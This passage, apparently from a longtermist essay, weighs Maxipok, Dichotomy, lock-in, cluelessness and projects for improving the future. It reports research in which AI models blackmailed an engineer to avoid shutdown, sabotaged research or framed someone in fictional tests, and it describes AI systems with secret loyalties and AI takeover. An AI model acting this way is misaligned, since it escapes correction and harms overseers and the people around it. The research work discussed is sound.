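The term before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The term after it is the trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

Their main example is set in a future where advanced bioweapons would let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If a surviving future without the government is worth 1, then:

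- existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- overall impact = −0.04

Anyone who follows Maxipok should support the government, because it removes the risk, and a 5% loss is much too small to count as an existential catastrophe. But the government lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95. The same 5% loss would be worth accepting if the original risk were above 5%. To tell whether the government is worth having, we therefore have to estimate the trajectory impact, which a follower of Maxipok would ignore.

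### Why the rule needs Dichotomy

To test Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi define it as the principle that, in the decisions that matter most for the far future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best on existential impact. "Near-best" might mean at least 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" at least 88%. If the only alternative to the world government is to do nothing, this principle fails, because doing nothing is best overall and has no existential impact.

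The principle would hold if cases like this never came up, and Dichotomy, if true, would rule them out. Under Dichotomy, likely futures form one cluster near zero and another at a very high value, and nothing we do can produce an outcome outside these clusters. MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions they consider fairly harmless: we can change the odds of ending up in the lower cluster, and the differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between them. Then the only way to do a great deal of good is to move the future from the lower cluster to the higher one, which means preventing an existential catastrophe.

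Dichotomy looks doubtful from the start. The dictator of a global regime that nobody could overthrow might aim for the best possible world, the worst or anything in between. But MacAskill and Assadi think there are three interesting arguments for Dichotomy, and they answer each one.

### Would most surviving societies end up near the best?

As MacAskill and Assadi read it, one reason Bostrom gave Beckstead for expecting a sharp division is roughly that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. Societies might converge because people eventually work out what is right and do it, or because cultural competition eliminates every other way of life.

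The dictator is a problem for both explanations. An immortal ruler might learn what is good and not care. If moral beliefs were so motivating that he couldn't help acting on them, he could protect his present goals by never learning what is good. And because he would hold all the power, he would have no competitors to eliminate him. Even without a dictator, people might put their own interests or an ideology first, or find that earlier decisions prevent them from acting on their values. MacAskill and Assadi also expect future people to understand cultural evolution well enough to coordinate against it.

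A better argument for convergence is that future people could be rich enough for even a weak wish to do good to determine how they use almost all their resources. People's selfish wants are often fairly easy to satisfy, while their wish to do good may have no limit. Someone with what economists call quasilinear preferences might spend her first million dollars on herself, but after that value another dollar's worth of good more than another dollar's worth of luxury. If she then inherited a trillion dollars, she would spend 99.9999% of it on doing good.

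But unlimited wants needn't be moral. Some people might want to live for as long as possible, or to collect galaxies. One person's wish to be the richest in the world can be satisfied, but if many people have that wish, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. People with moral motives may also be mistaken about what is good, and fill the universe with temples to their god. Great wealth would therefore amplify whatever unlimited wants people have, which seems a good reason to care what those wants are.

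One reader on the EA Forum defended a narrower kind of convergence, in which people who want to do whatever is right, but aren't sure what that is, may come to similar views once they pool their evidence. The reader granted that this wouldn't happen among people who care about particular things, because someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows can agree on all the facts and still want different things. Those who did converge might also settle on a mistaken view. If nobody could change that, it would still support Dichotomy, but the higher cluster would be well below the best feasible future.

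A near-best future would also be easy to reach if value had a low upper limit. Many people find such a limit intuitive, since they wouldn't give up a certain common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. But the limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it. It would also have to be high enough that we aren't near it already, because otherwise there would be little to gain from surviving. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that badness has a limit, because if a huge number of beings live in agony, ten times as many seems about ten times as bad. Futures would then range from excellent to appallingly bad, and there would be no reason to expect them to form two clusters. Our descendants could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If a common-sense utopia is already close to the upper limit, even a one-in-10²² chance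 that someone will use all those systems to produce as much suffering as possible could make survival bad in expectation. Someone who accepted all this would have a reason to reject Maxipok.

### Would anything short of the best be worth much?

Dichotomy could be true even if societies never converge and value has no low upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium would be the computing hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule of energy. Perhaps a civilisation that filled its galaxies with valorium would produce so much value that every other civilisation would be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call this Extremity of the Best, and define it as the claim that uses of resources that are worthwhile but not near-best produce, on average, less than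 a thousandth as much value as near-best uses.

The case for this depends on how future people are likely to use their resources. The fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless does little to support it. Nearly all of them also fail to be working cars, yet General Motors makes cars, because people choose which arrangements to make, and nobody would ever choose most of the worthless ones.

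Human experience gives mixed evidence on whether some experiences are vastly better than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence that experiences can differ by a factor of a thousand, which takes about ten doublings. On the other hand, our sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some sign that pleasure does too, which would make extreme peaks less likely. But this might hold only within one kind of experience. For example, the joy of holding a newborn might be worth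 millions of times as much as the pleasure of ice cream, although picking up its twin as well would not double that joy.

MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a thought experiment in which you choose between ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of your life and three days of the best experience possible followed by almost ten years of feeling neutral. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so if you think the ten good years contain more wellbeing, you are rating the best possible experience at less than about 1,200 times as good as the best you have had. MacAskill and Assadi find the ten good years intuitively better, or at least not clearly worse.

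MacAskill and Assadi admit that we may lack imagination. Natural selection favored making terrible pain easy to produce, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, and nothing can improve those chances nearly as fast. Minds designed differently might feel joy as intense as our worst pain. The comparison is even harder if pleasure isn't all that matters. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, for example, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic about Extremity of the Best, which seems right.

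Even if it is true, it doesn't favour the takeover researcher. A civilisation that used its resources in typical ways would achieve less than 0.1% of the value of one that produced valorium, so it would count as failing to survive even under MacAskill and Trammell's threshold. A values researcher who made people more likely to aim for valorium would be preventing an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok would apply to his work too.

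### Dividing the universe

Being agnostic about valorium leaves Dichotomy possible, so MacAskill and Assadi need arguments that work either way. They point out that different groups may control different parts of the universe. If the groups that produce valorium have 25% of all resources, the future will have about 25% of the best feasible value. Their share could be anything from 0% to 100%. Individuals might also spend some of their wealth on themselves, some on what is right and some on what they wrongly believe to be right.

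The division of star systems may be settled early, since groups might be able to hold whichever ones they reach first. If we could raise the better groups' share from 25% to 26%, the future would be worth about 4% more. This would not count as preventing an existential catastrophe, because a one-point difference is not drastic.

The EA Forum reader who defended convergence thought that dividing the universe could support Dichotomy instead. With vast numbers of groups, good and bad choices would average out, and most surviving futures would be worth about the same. Suppose each group has a 10% chance of producing valorium, independently of the others. With ten equal groups, the share of the universe held by those producing valorium averages 10%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 9.5 percentage points. With a million equal groups, the standard deviation is only 0.03 points.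 If surviving futures were that similar, and we could not change the average, only preventing a catastrophe before the groups spread out would matter.

Although the outcomes would be alike, we might be able to change all of them at once. If better moral advice before settlement raised each group's chance of producing valorium from 10% to 11%, almost every surviving future would be worth about 10% more. The groups probably wouldn't be independent either, because they would share a history and perhaps the same AI systems. A large number of groups therefore supports Maxipok only if we can't affect what they have in common.

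### Averaging over theories

MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a limit or how extreme the best uses of resources are. If we average a distribution with two peaks and one with a single broad hump, a good deal of probability ends up in the middle. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's short version of the paper, calls this uncertainty perhaps the deepest problem for Dichotomy.

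Averaging probabilities isn't enough, because a funder also has to consider how much is at stake in each case. MacAskill and Assadi accept that their argument fails if far more is at stake where Dichotomy is true. Their world government shows how this could happen. Suppose the foundation gives Dichotomy even odds. If it is false, a surviving future is worth 1 unit, and the government does 0.04 units of harm, as before. If it is true, a surviving future is worth k units and the government's flaws make no lasting difference, so removing the 1% risk gains 0.01k units. The government's expected impact is then

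0.5 × 0.01k − 0.5 × 0.04

When k is 1, this is −0.015, so the foundation should oppose the government. When k is 4, it is zero, and when k is 1,000, it is almost 5 units. The middling futures are equally likely in all three cases, but they barely affect the decision when k is 1,000.

MacAskill and Assadi reject one possible argument that more would be at stake if Dichotomy were true. The argument is that societies will converge if there are moral facts to discover, and that nothing matters nearly as much if there aren't. They answer that moral facts wouldn't guarantee convergence, because people could ignore them or make sure they never hear the arguments. A low limit on value doesn't raise the stakes either, since it gives us no reason to think that the best futures are better.

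Extremity of the Best is harder to dismiss, because the stakes if it is true depend on how we compare value between theories. If we assume that the best feasible future is better than nothing by the same amount on every theory, the stakes are equal by definition. If we assume instead that something ordinary, such as stubbing a toe, is equally bad on every theory, then the best future is far more valuable if Extremity of the Best is true.

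MacAskill and Assadi object that the second method lets ever more extreme theories dominate. Someone who gives extra weight to a theory on which the best uses of resources are 1,000 times better than typical ones should also consider a theory on which they are 100,000 times better. The more extreme theory will count for more unless it is at least a hundred times less likely. The same reasoning applies to a theory with a factor of ten billion, and so on.

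This is a good reason to distrust the toe-stubbing method, but it doesn't show that the stakes are equal. In the example, the foundation would change its mind about the world government if it thought the stakes were just five times higher under Dichotomy. The argument from uncertainty is therefore weaker than MacAskill and Assadi suggest. The division of resources is a more serious problem for Dichotomy, because it applies no matter how good valorium is.

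### Are most harmful lock-ins catastrophes anyway?

Cotton-Barratt also finds strict Dichotomy implausible (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, EA Forum), but he is sympathetic to a weaker claim. He suspects that most harmful things we could predictably lock in would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been. They would then count as existential catastrophes, which anyone who follows Maxipok would already be trying to prevent. He accepts exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that does good things with its half and one that doesn't.

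If most harmful lock-ins destroy nearly all the value, focusing only on those might be enough for practical purposes. For example, if nine in ten harmful lock-ins leave 5% of the value and the tenth leaves half, the milder ones account for only about 6% of the expected loss, so a funder who ignored them would miss very little. But if half of all harmful lock-ins were mild, they would account for about a third of the loss.

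Nobody knows the real proportions. In a comment on the Forum, MacAskill estimated a more than 50% chance that some event by 2100 meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation, and a less than 1% chance of an event that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. So he thinks extinction is a small part of what could go wrong or right. This doesn't count against Cotton-Barratt, because the larger figure includes AI takeover and could come mainly from the near-total losses Cotton-Barratt has in mind.

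Another reader thought that reaching a great future requires getting so many things right that, without a thorough process of reflection, we will end up with close to zero value. This sounds like Dichotomy, but the reader added that the outcome would also depend on what percentage of resources people used as that process recommended, which could be any percentage.

If Cotton-Barratt is right, Maxipok covers much of what the values researcher might do, such as preventing a bad constitution from becoming permanent. It still leaves out improvements to a future that would be mediocre anyway. If civilisation is heading for a future with 10% of the best feasible value, raising that to 12% would make the future a fifth more valuable without preventing any catastrophe.

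### A simple rule and a broad coalition

So far the dispute has been about how value varies between possible futures and whether we can change it. But Maxipok could be a useful rule even if Dichotomy is false. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is a mistake to call Maxipok false, because it is a heuristic. He thinks we should judge it by how often it gives good answers, compared with other rules that people might reasonably have adopted. "Strong maxipok", his name for the claim that nearly everyone who wants to do good impartially should adopt Maxipok as a guiding principle, can be false. He has argued against it because other heuristics may work better.

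He also thinks MacAskill and Assadi attack an unusually strong version of the rule, which only an unusually strong version of Dichotomy could support. He grants that they openly replace Bostrom's principle with their own, but he isn't sure he would have accepted the replacement even when he broadly believed in Maxipok. They can refute their version by showing that some of the best actions do little to prevent catastrophe. Before giving up a heuristic, he would also want practical guidance for finding better actions and a reason to expect that people who follow it will do more good.

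This is a fair criticism of the world-government case. The case shows that Maxipok can give a bad answer, but not how often it does, and Bostrom's 2013 caveat already allows for exceptions. Even so, MacAskill and Assadi are criticizing a position that people have taken. Cotton-Barratt himself accepts that Bostrom sometimes seems to support the strong version and that others have invoked it.

MacAskill and Assadi propose that longtermists instead work on "grand challenges", events whose surrounding decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. In general, they would avoid bad lock-ins and improve any that occur. For example, countries could temporarily ban space settlement or write treaties that lapse unless renewed. Their rule covers more than Maxipok but is harder to use. Someone has to judge whether a decision could change the value of the whole future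 by 0.1%, and the threshold doesn't show which option to choose.

Maxipok is also less simple than it looks. A reader of Forethought's summary objected that the rule assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. Some people want to stop or slow AI development and others want to press on and solve alignment before less careful developers build something dangerous, yet both groups could be following Maxipok.

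People who disagree about values can still share the goal of avoiding catastrophe, and this may be the rule's greatest practical advantage. One commenter on the EA Forum thought that the US, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on a procedure for deciding. When Tremlett invited questions for the March 2025 symposium, his example was whether any work to improve the future has as much moral support as reducing extinction risk. People who try to improve the future without a broad coalition may be tempted to impose their own plan on others, and a struggle over whose plan wins could itself end in catastrophe.

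But some improvements don't require people to agree on values. Countries that distrust one another all have a reason to stop the others from taking permanent control, and they could postpone claims to other star systems without agreeing on what those systems are for. A values researcher who worked on safeguards like these might find nearly as much support as the takeover researcher, but one who promoted a particular idea of the good life probably wouldn't. The foundation can include this difference in its estimate of how much each candidate would achieve. Maxipok is a reasonable default for a funder who can't make such estimates, but it doesn't justify ignoring them.

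## Testing whether an improvement would last

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still concentrate on preventing extinction, because extinction is permanent and most reforms aren't. If the values researcher's improvements would fade over the centuries, which longtermists call "washing out", they would make no difference to almost all of the future. Hutchinson (2026) writes in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that our actions have a very strong tendency to wash out, often within years and especially over millennia.

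Suppose a reform makes the world 5% better for as long as it lasts, but has a 1% chance of collapsing in any given century. It will last about 10,000 years on average. If civilisation lasts a billion years, the reform makes the whole future only 0.00005% better. But if it also has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, that chance is worth 0.05%, a thousand times as much. The values researcher therefore needs some mechanism that could make an improvement permanent, even if the mechanism is unlikely to work.

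### What the objection rules out

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi discuss a strict version of the objection, which they call persistence scepticism. On this view, the effects of everything except the extinction of human-originating civilisation eventually fade, even those of world wars and global dictatorships. They point out that this would support the narrower rule of maximising the chance that human-originating civilisation survives, not Maxipok.

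Since an AI takeover wouldn't end that civilisation, a strict sceptic has no long-run reason to fund most work on AI alignment. On this view, the foundation should turn down both its candidates and look for someone who works on pandemics. MacAskill suggests that even that person's work might be worth 75% less than it seems if the species or aliens that replaced us would do as well as we would.

Washing out therefore counts against both candidates, and the foundation can't use it to choose the takeover researcher over the values researcher. The foundation might still think that human-led futures differ much less from one another than from AI-led ones, but it would need a separate argument for that.

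### How AI could enforce a constitution

Human history has been in constant flux, but MacAskill thinks this is little evidence that the flux will continue. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that history could settle, so he also needs to explain how that could happen.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, describe one. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly. It would also make it possible to build institutions that pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. MacAskill's example of an AI-enforced constitution, in his essay for Forethought, shows how this might work. The dominant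 power takes four steps:

1. It trains an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AI the means to do so. The AI might run the country, or all police and military AI systems might obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AI, and stop anyone from building systems that are disloyal.
3. It stores copies of the AI's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
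4. Whenever the enforcing systems have learned something new, it reloads the original AI to check that they still have the same goal.

The last step has no human equivalent. MacAskill compares it to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, provided each could verify that the other's police and military AI systems were loyal to the treaty.

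The first step assumes that somebody has solved alignment, which is the problem the takeover researcher works on. If the original AI only appears to share the constitution's goals, every backup will have the same flaw, and the checks will preserve it.

New ideas could also make a constitution hard to interpret. It might protect "persons", and a thousand years later there might be minds that split and merge at will. An original AI that has learned nothing since its creation may not understand the case, but if it learns enough to understand, its own reading of the constitution may change. The drafters could include rules for handling new ideas, but they would have to write those rules before knowing what the ideas were.

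Chance errors are a smaller worry. If three copies each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of misjudging a case, their majority vote will be wrong only about three times in a million. But exact copies tend to make the same mistakes, and over millions of years even rare errors will happen, so the system has to be able to correct an error before it spreads.

These problems might change a constitution a great deal without erasing its influence. MacAskill adopts Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of lock-in, which requires only that an event greatly narrows the range of likely long-run outcomes. For example, the US or China might become the dominant power and later change its government many times, but the far future could still depend on which country had become dominant. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how uncertain we are about that value,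 to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction and AI takeover. He bases this estimate on judgement rather than calculation.

### Why first claims in space might endure

An improvement could also last without anyone enforcing it, if it affected who first settles the stars. MacAskill and Assadi think star systems may be "defense-dominant", meaning a group could hold one against a much richer attacker. They give four reasons: the distances are enormous, a particular target is hard to hit from light-years away, defenders could shield themselves with clouds of dust, and they could credibly threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If they are right, the first division of star systems could last indefinitely.

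That division might come soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every other galaxy we could reach. A "finders keepers" rule would let whoever was most powerful then keep most of the universe, while an auction would favour whoever was richest.

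Hutchinson doubts that the first spacecraft would settle the matter, because later and faster ones could overtake them. The risk depends on distance. A probe travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light reaches a star 100 light-years away only 11 months sooner than one travelling at 99%, so the slower probe would arrive first if it left a year earlier. On a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, the faster probe could leave more than 22,000 years later and still arrive first. Early claims to nearby stars therefore look fairly secure, but claims to distant galaxies aren't secure until nobody can build a faster probe.

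Attackers might also gain the advantage. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways past them. MacAskill replies that at technological maturity there will be nothing left to invent, so an advantage that survives until then could be permanent. But nobody knows whether the laws of physics ultimately make attack or defence easier. And a threat to destroy resources deters only attackers who want those resources, not a group that simply wants its neighbours gone.

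Even a perfect defence protects only ownership. The owners could still trade their stars, leave them to heirs with other values, or change their minds. For their values to last, the owners would need something like an AI-enforced constitution or an end to generational turnover. MacAskill thinks technology could bring that about, since people might live indefinitely or choose their descendants' preferences. He imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of it.

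### From ten years of power to permanent power

A ruler doesn't need any of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, then use the 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his version with Assadi, a dictator secures 10 years and then 20 more, during which AGI arrives and makes the regime permanent.

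For this to work, the regime's risk of falling has to drop quickly. If it has a 10% chance of falling in each of these lengthening periods, it has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten, which cover about 10,000 years, and it will eventually fall. If the risk instead halves with each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

New technology could raise or lower the risk. AI might keep a dictator alive indefinitely, but Hutchinson notes that breakthroughs have often upset the balance of power, and AI would bring many in a short time. The regime could also fall to a foreign rival or a member of the inner circle, or the dictator might decide to give up power.

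Good institutions could last in the same way. MacAskill suggests that if the US wins the race to superintelligence and builds its liberal principles into AI-enforced institutions, the country's founders will have shaped the far future from the eighteenth century. This makes the values researcher's task easier, because an improvement made today has to survive only until a stronger mechanism can preserve it. But whoever controls that mechanism must also have adopted the improvement.

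### Three tests

MacAskill requires three things of an effect before it can answer the washing-out objection. The foundation can turn them into questions about any project:

- **Dependence:** could the outcome easily have been different if we had acted differently?
- **Persistence:** would the effect last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future?
- **Direction:** can we tell whether the effect makes the future better or worse?

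His mechanisms mainly concern persistence. They also make dependence plausible, since who writes the first AI-enforced constitution could matter a great deal. We can learn much less from them about direction. If the future is equally likely to be worth anything between 0% and 20% of the best feasible one, an event that fixes it at 10% removes all the uncertainty but leaves the expected value unchanged.

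In 2025, one reviewer of the *Better Futures* series found the arguments for dependence and persistence surprisingly strong, but thought MacAskill had given no evidence about direction. Immortality, for example, would certainly shape the future, but immortal people might learn from their mistakes and become much wiser than we are.

This criticism is slightly unfair, because MacAskill does give reasons to expect a global dictatorship to be bad. People who seize power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments. But MacAskill says much less about whether immortality or designed descendants would be good or bad overall, so the criticism is right about most of his list. Direction, meaning whether a change would be good or bad overall, is also the test that a values researcher is most likely to fail.

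### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think every project fails this test. Mogensen (2019) argued in *Maximal cluelessness* that many of effective altruism's priorities are hard to defend once we take seriously how important and obscure the indirect effects of our actions are. DiGiovanni (2025) adds in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that we haven't thought of many of the relevant futures. In August 2026 the EA Forum devoted a week to critiques of his argument. Tremlett, who had organised the debate between preventing extinction and improving the future, now asked whether both options might be "bankrupt".

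DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three steps. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to think that an ideal version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give the first a higher expected value. We have no such reason if our picture of the consequences is too coarse. Our picture of any action's effects on the whole future is too coarse to give us one.

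He therefore represents the value of an action as a range that covers every reasonable way of filling in what we don't know. Suppose a project's range runs from −2 to +3 units. Reasonable views then differ on whether it does harm or good, so we have no impartial reason to prefer it to doing nothing. The two options still aren't equal, because if they were, a small bonus would decide between them. Adding 0.1 to every estimate gives −1.9 to +3.1, which leaves the sign unclear.

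In *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, Buhler (2025) rejects the obvious reply that effects we can't foresee are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out. Buhler argues that this reasoning works for a fair coin, where we have no evidence either way, but not for the far future, where we have evidence on both sides and no idea how to weigh it. For example, aliens who took over our part of space might be wiser than we are, but they might also be unusually callous, because civilisations that don't care about the suffering they cause may spread fastest. These arguments give us no reason to put the odds at exactly 50%.

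Buhler also doubts that we should trust our intuitions here. People who couldn't reason about everyday dangers tended to die, but misjudging what would be good for the far future didn't affect anyone's survival, so evolution didn't select for good judgment about it. This is a reason for humility, but it doesn't show that careful argument about the far future is no better than chance. DiGiovanni considers whether our guesses might be slightly better than chance, and replies that we have no direct evidence that they are and that the possibilities we think of may be a biased sample.

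The dispute matters because a project's value depends heavily on how well we can guess whether it will do good or harm. If the possible good and harm are equally large, and we have a probability p of being right about which we will get, the project is worth 2p − 1 times what it would be worth if we were certain. At 60% it keeps a fifth of its value, and at 55% a tenth. MacAskill, replying to Hutchinson, accepts that cluelessness lowers his estimate of the chance of an event with lasting and predictable effects, but he doesn't think it lowers it enough to put preventing extinction first. DiGiovanni would say that we can't settle on a value for p. If the reasonable values run from 45% to 60%, the project is worth anything from −10% to +20% of its full value.

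His standard seems too strict. Under it, if 99 reasonable ways of filling in the details favour a project and one counts slightly against it, the foundation still has no reason to prefer the project. A funder could sensibly give some weight to the 99. But this helps only if the estimates heavily favour one side, and for many projects aimed at the far future, nobody has shown that they do.

DiGiovanni's argument applies only to impartial reasons based on all the consequences, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters. The foundation could still choose between its candidates out of compassion for people alive today.

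### Does extinction prevention escape?

Preventing extinction passes the persistence test more easily than most reforms, but it can still fail. If we save humanity this decade and it dies out a few decades later, the effect doesn't last, so the long-run case for preventing extinction depends on a lasting fall in risk, which Thorstad doubts. People who expect such a fall often cite space settlement. But as Ben Millwood commented on Hutchinson's post, if settlement protects humanity, it may also protect the settlers' ideas and institutions.

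It is also hard to tell whether reducing existential risk would be good. Buhler thinks we have to judge, among other things, whether people would spread suffering wildlife to other planets, whether digital minds would have good lives, and who would replace us if we died out. We could try to avoid these questions by surviving now and leaving the decision to our descendants. That assumes that they will know better than we do, that they will reach the correct answer, and that the gain if survival turns out to be good is larger than the loss if it turns out to be bad. *Axiological Cluelessness*, a 2025 preprint, concludes that a strong form of ignorance about the future's net value makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities.

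Even someone who is sure that extinction would be bad has to know whether a given project makes it less likely. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in the Forum's 2026 contest, explores this through a train journey. The first stop is a button that would certainly end humanity, which almost nobody would press. Later examples include stopping a superintelligent AI that wants to kill everyone, and then persuading the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously. That last project might backfire by making the US more afraid of Russia and readier to retaliate, or by drawing attention away from AI. At each stop the case for acting gets a little weaker, and the passengers disagree about where it becomes arbitrary.

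The story is also a problem for DiGiovanni, who has to explain why every choice that real people face falls past the line. It suggests that cluelessness is a matter of degree. One advantage of work against extinction is that we can often check part of it soon. For example, we can find out whether a mask stops a virus, but not whether a constitution improves the next million years.

The takeover researcher has only some of this advantage. She can test whether a method makes AI systems follow instructions, but not whether a human-led civilisation would turn out better than an AI-led one. The values researcher's comparisons are probably harder still, so cluelessness is a reason to discount his work more than hers, though hers is also uncertain.

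### A space treaty signed now

Suppose countries sign a treaty this year that bans anyone from claiming another star system until 2060, when the ban lapses unless they renew it.

The treaty passes the dependence test only if it changes what countries do. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids them to claim territory beyond Earth, so a new ban might add little. The new ban would have no effect if settlement were still impossible in 2060, and a single dominant power could ignore it. It matters most if AI makes settlement possible early and several countries are strong enough to hold one another to their promises. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it changes who gets the first star systems.

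The treaty's effect can outlast the treaty itself, as long as the treaty is in force when someone would otherwise have made the first claims. After that, the owners' ability to defend their systems would preserve the result. If there is a 50% chance that first claims endure, the treaty has a 5% chance of a permanent effect.

It is much less clear whether the effect of a delay would be good or bad. A delay would give people more time to think about how to divide the universe, perhaps with help from AI, and might let poorer countries catch up. But careful countries might wait while a reckless one prepared in secret, or the strongest power in 2060 might be a dictatorship. The reviewer who criticised the series added that a treaty signed now could do harm if superintelligent AI would have helped us write a better one later.

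If the foundation is 60% confident that the delay would help, and the possible benefit and harm are equally large, the treaty is worth the same as a 1% chance of a permanent improvement. If its confidence could reasonably be anywhere from 45% to 60%, the treaty is worth between −0.5% and +1% of that improvement, and DiGiovanni would say we can't tell whether to support it.

The renewal clause helps if the treaty turns out to be bad, because countries could let it lapse or replace it with a better one. It also adds a risk that the ban will lapse just before the first launches. A longer ban would remove that risk but do more damage if delay turned out to be a mistake. Before he campaigns for either version, the values researcher should find out who would gain from the delay.

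## Judging what can be done to improve surviving futures

The values researcher still has no job description. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill writes that the case for work on Flourishing depends on what concrete actions are available, and he suggests about a dozen. He warns that nobody has studied them closely and that many could turn out to be misguided or even harmful. For each one, the foundation needs to know what its researcher would do this year, whose agreement that would require, and how to tell whether it was working.

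### Preventing AI-enabled coups

A would-be dictator today needs soldiers and officials who will obey, but advanced AI could replace them. MacAskill draws on an analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who see three dangers. Leaders could have AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to an institution. AI systems could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that excels at strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons design.

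The researcher could start work on secret loyalties now, for instance by training a small model to favour one person covertly and testing whether auditors notice. A single AI company could run such tests on its own systems and tighten security to limit even senior executives' access to them. Other safeguards need governments, which could buy military AI from several companies, share oversight between branches of the state and require AI systems to follow the law. A good early sign would be a leading company letting outsiders test its models for hidden loyalties, or a defence ministry writing such tests into its contracts.

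If AI can keep a regime in power permanently, preventing one coup could affect everything that comes later. Nearly everyone outside the plot would agree that the coup was bad, so researchers can work on preventing it without settling what an ideal future looks like. But an AI system that refuses to help anyone overthrow a government would also refuse people who are resisting a dictator. And a ministry that buys from several suppliers puts powerful systems in more hands.

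Stopping one country from dominating the others is harder. MacAskill suggests that democracies slow autocracies down with export controls and better protection against the theft of AI models, and that the US avoid building huge data centres in autocratic countries. In May 2025 the US did the opposite, announcing a large AI project in Abu Dhabi. He also worries that a democracy that got far ahead could turn autocratic once it no longer needed its citizens' labour. He therefore wants countries such as Germany and Japan, where the chipmaker TSMC is already building factories, to make the most advanced chips too. Chip factories take years to build, so these countries would have bargaining power if AI progress suddenly sped up. All this requires several governments to act, and MacAskill admits that it could contribute to an arms race.

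In January 2026 MacAskill followed up with work on an international project to build AGI and on a global convention to govern the rapid progress that might follow. He had argued in the earlier essay that a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The expected share is the same, so this argument will persuade only governments that dislike risk. Most governments probably dislike risk when their survival is at stake.

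### Choosing the character of advanced AI

MacAskill describes three main approaches to AI safety: "control", where the AI can't do harm even if it tries; "corrigibility", where it lets people correct it; and "value-alignment", where it wants to do good. He thinks value-alignment deserves more attention from people who care about Flourishing. If humans stay in charge, they will rely on AI advice, and an adviser with good character would push back against a selfish plan. If AI takes over anyway, its values will determine whether it fills the galaxies with paperclips, torture or something worthwhile.

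He would like AI systems to be uncertain about ethics and to want whatever is actually good, instead of following a fixed list of values. A system with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning might correct itself, while one with slightly wrong values would probably try to keep them. But he doubts companies will build such systems, because they want predictable, uncontroversial models.

The values researcher would need only one company's agreement to test ideas like these, and this area has more evidence than any of the others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct Anthropic models that sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, the AI could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training.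 A token is a short chunk of text, often a single word.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The AI resists and reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 0–1% |

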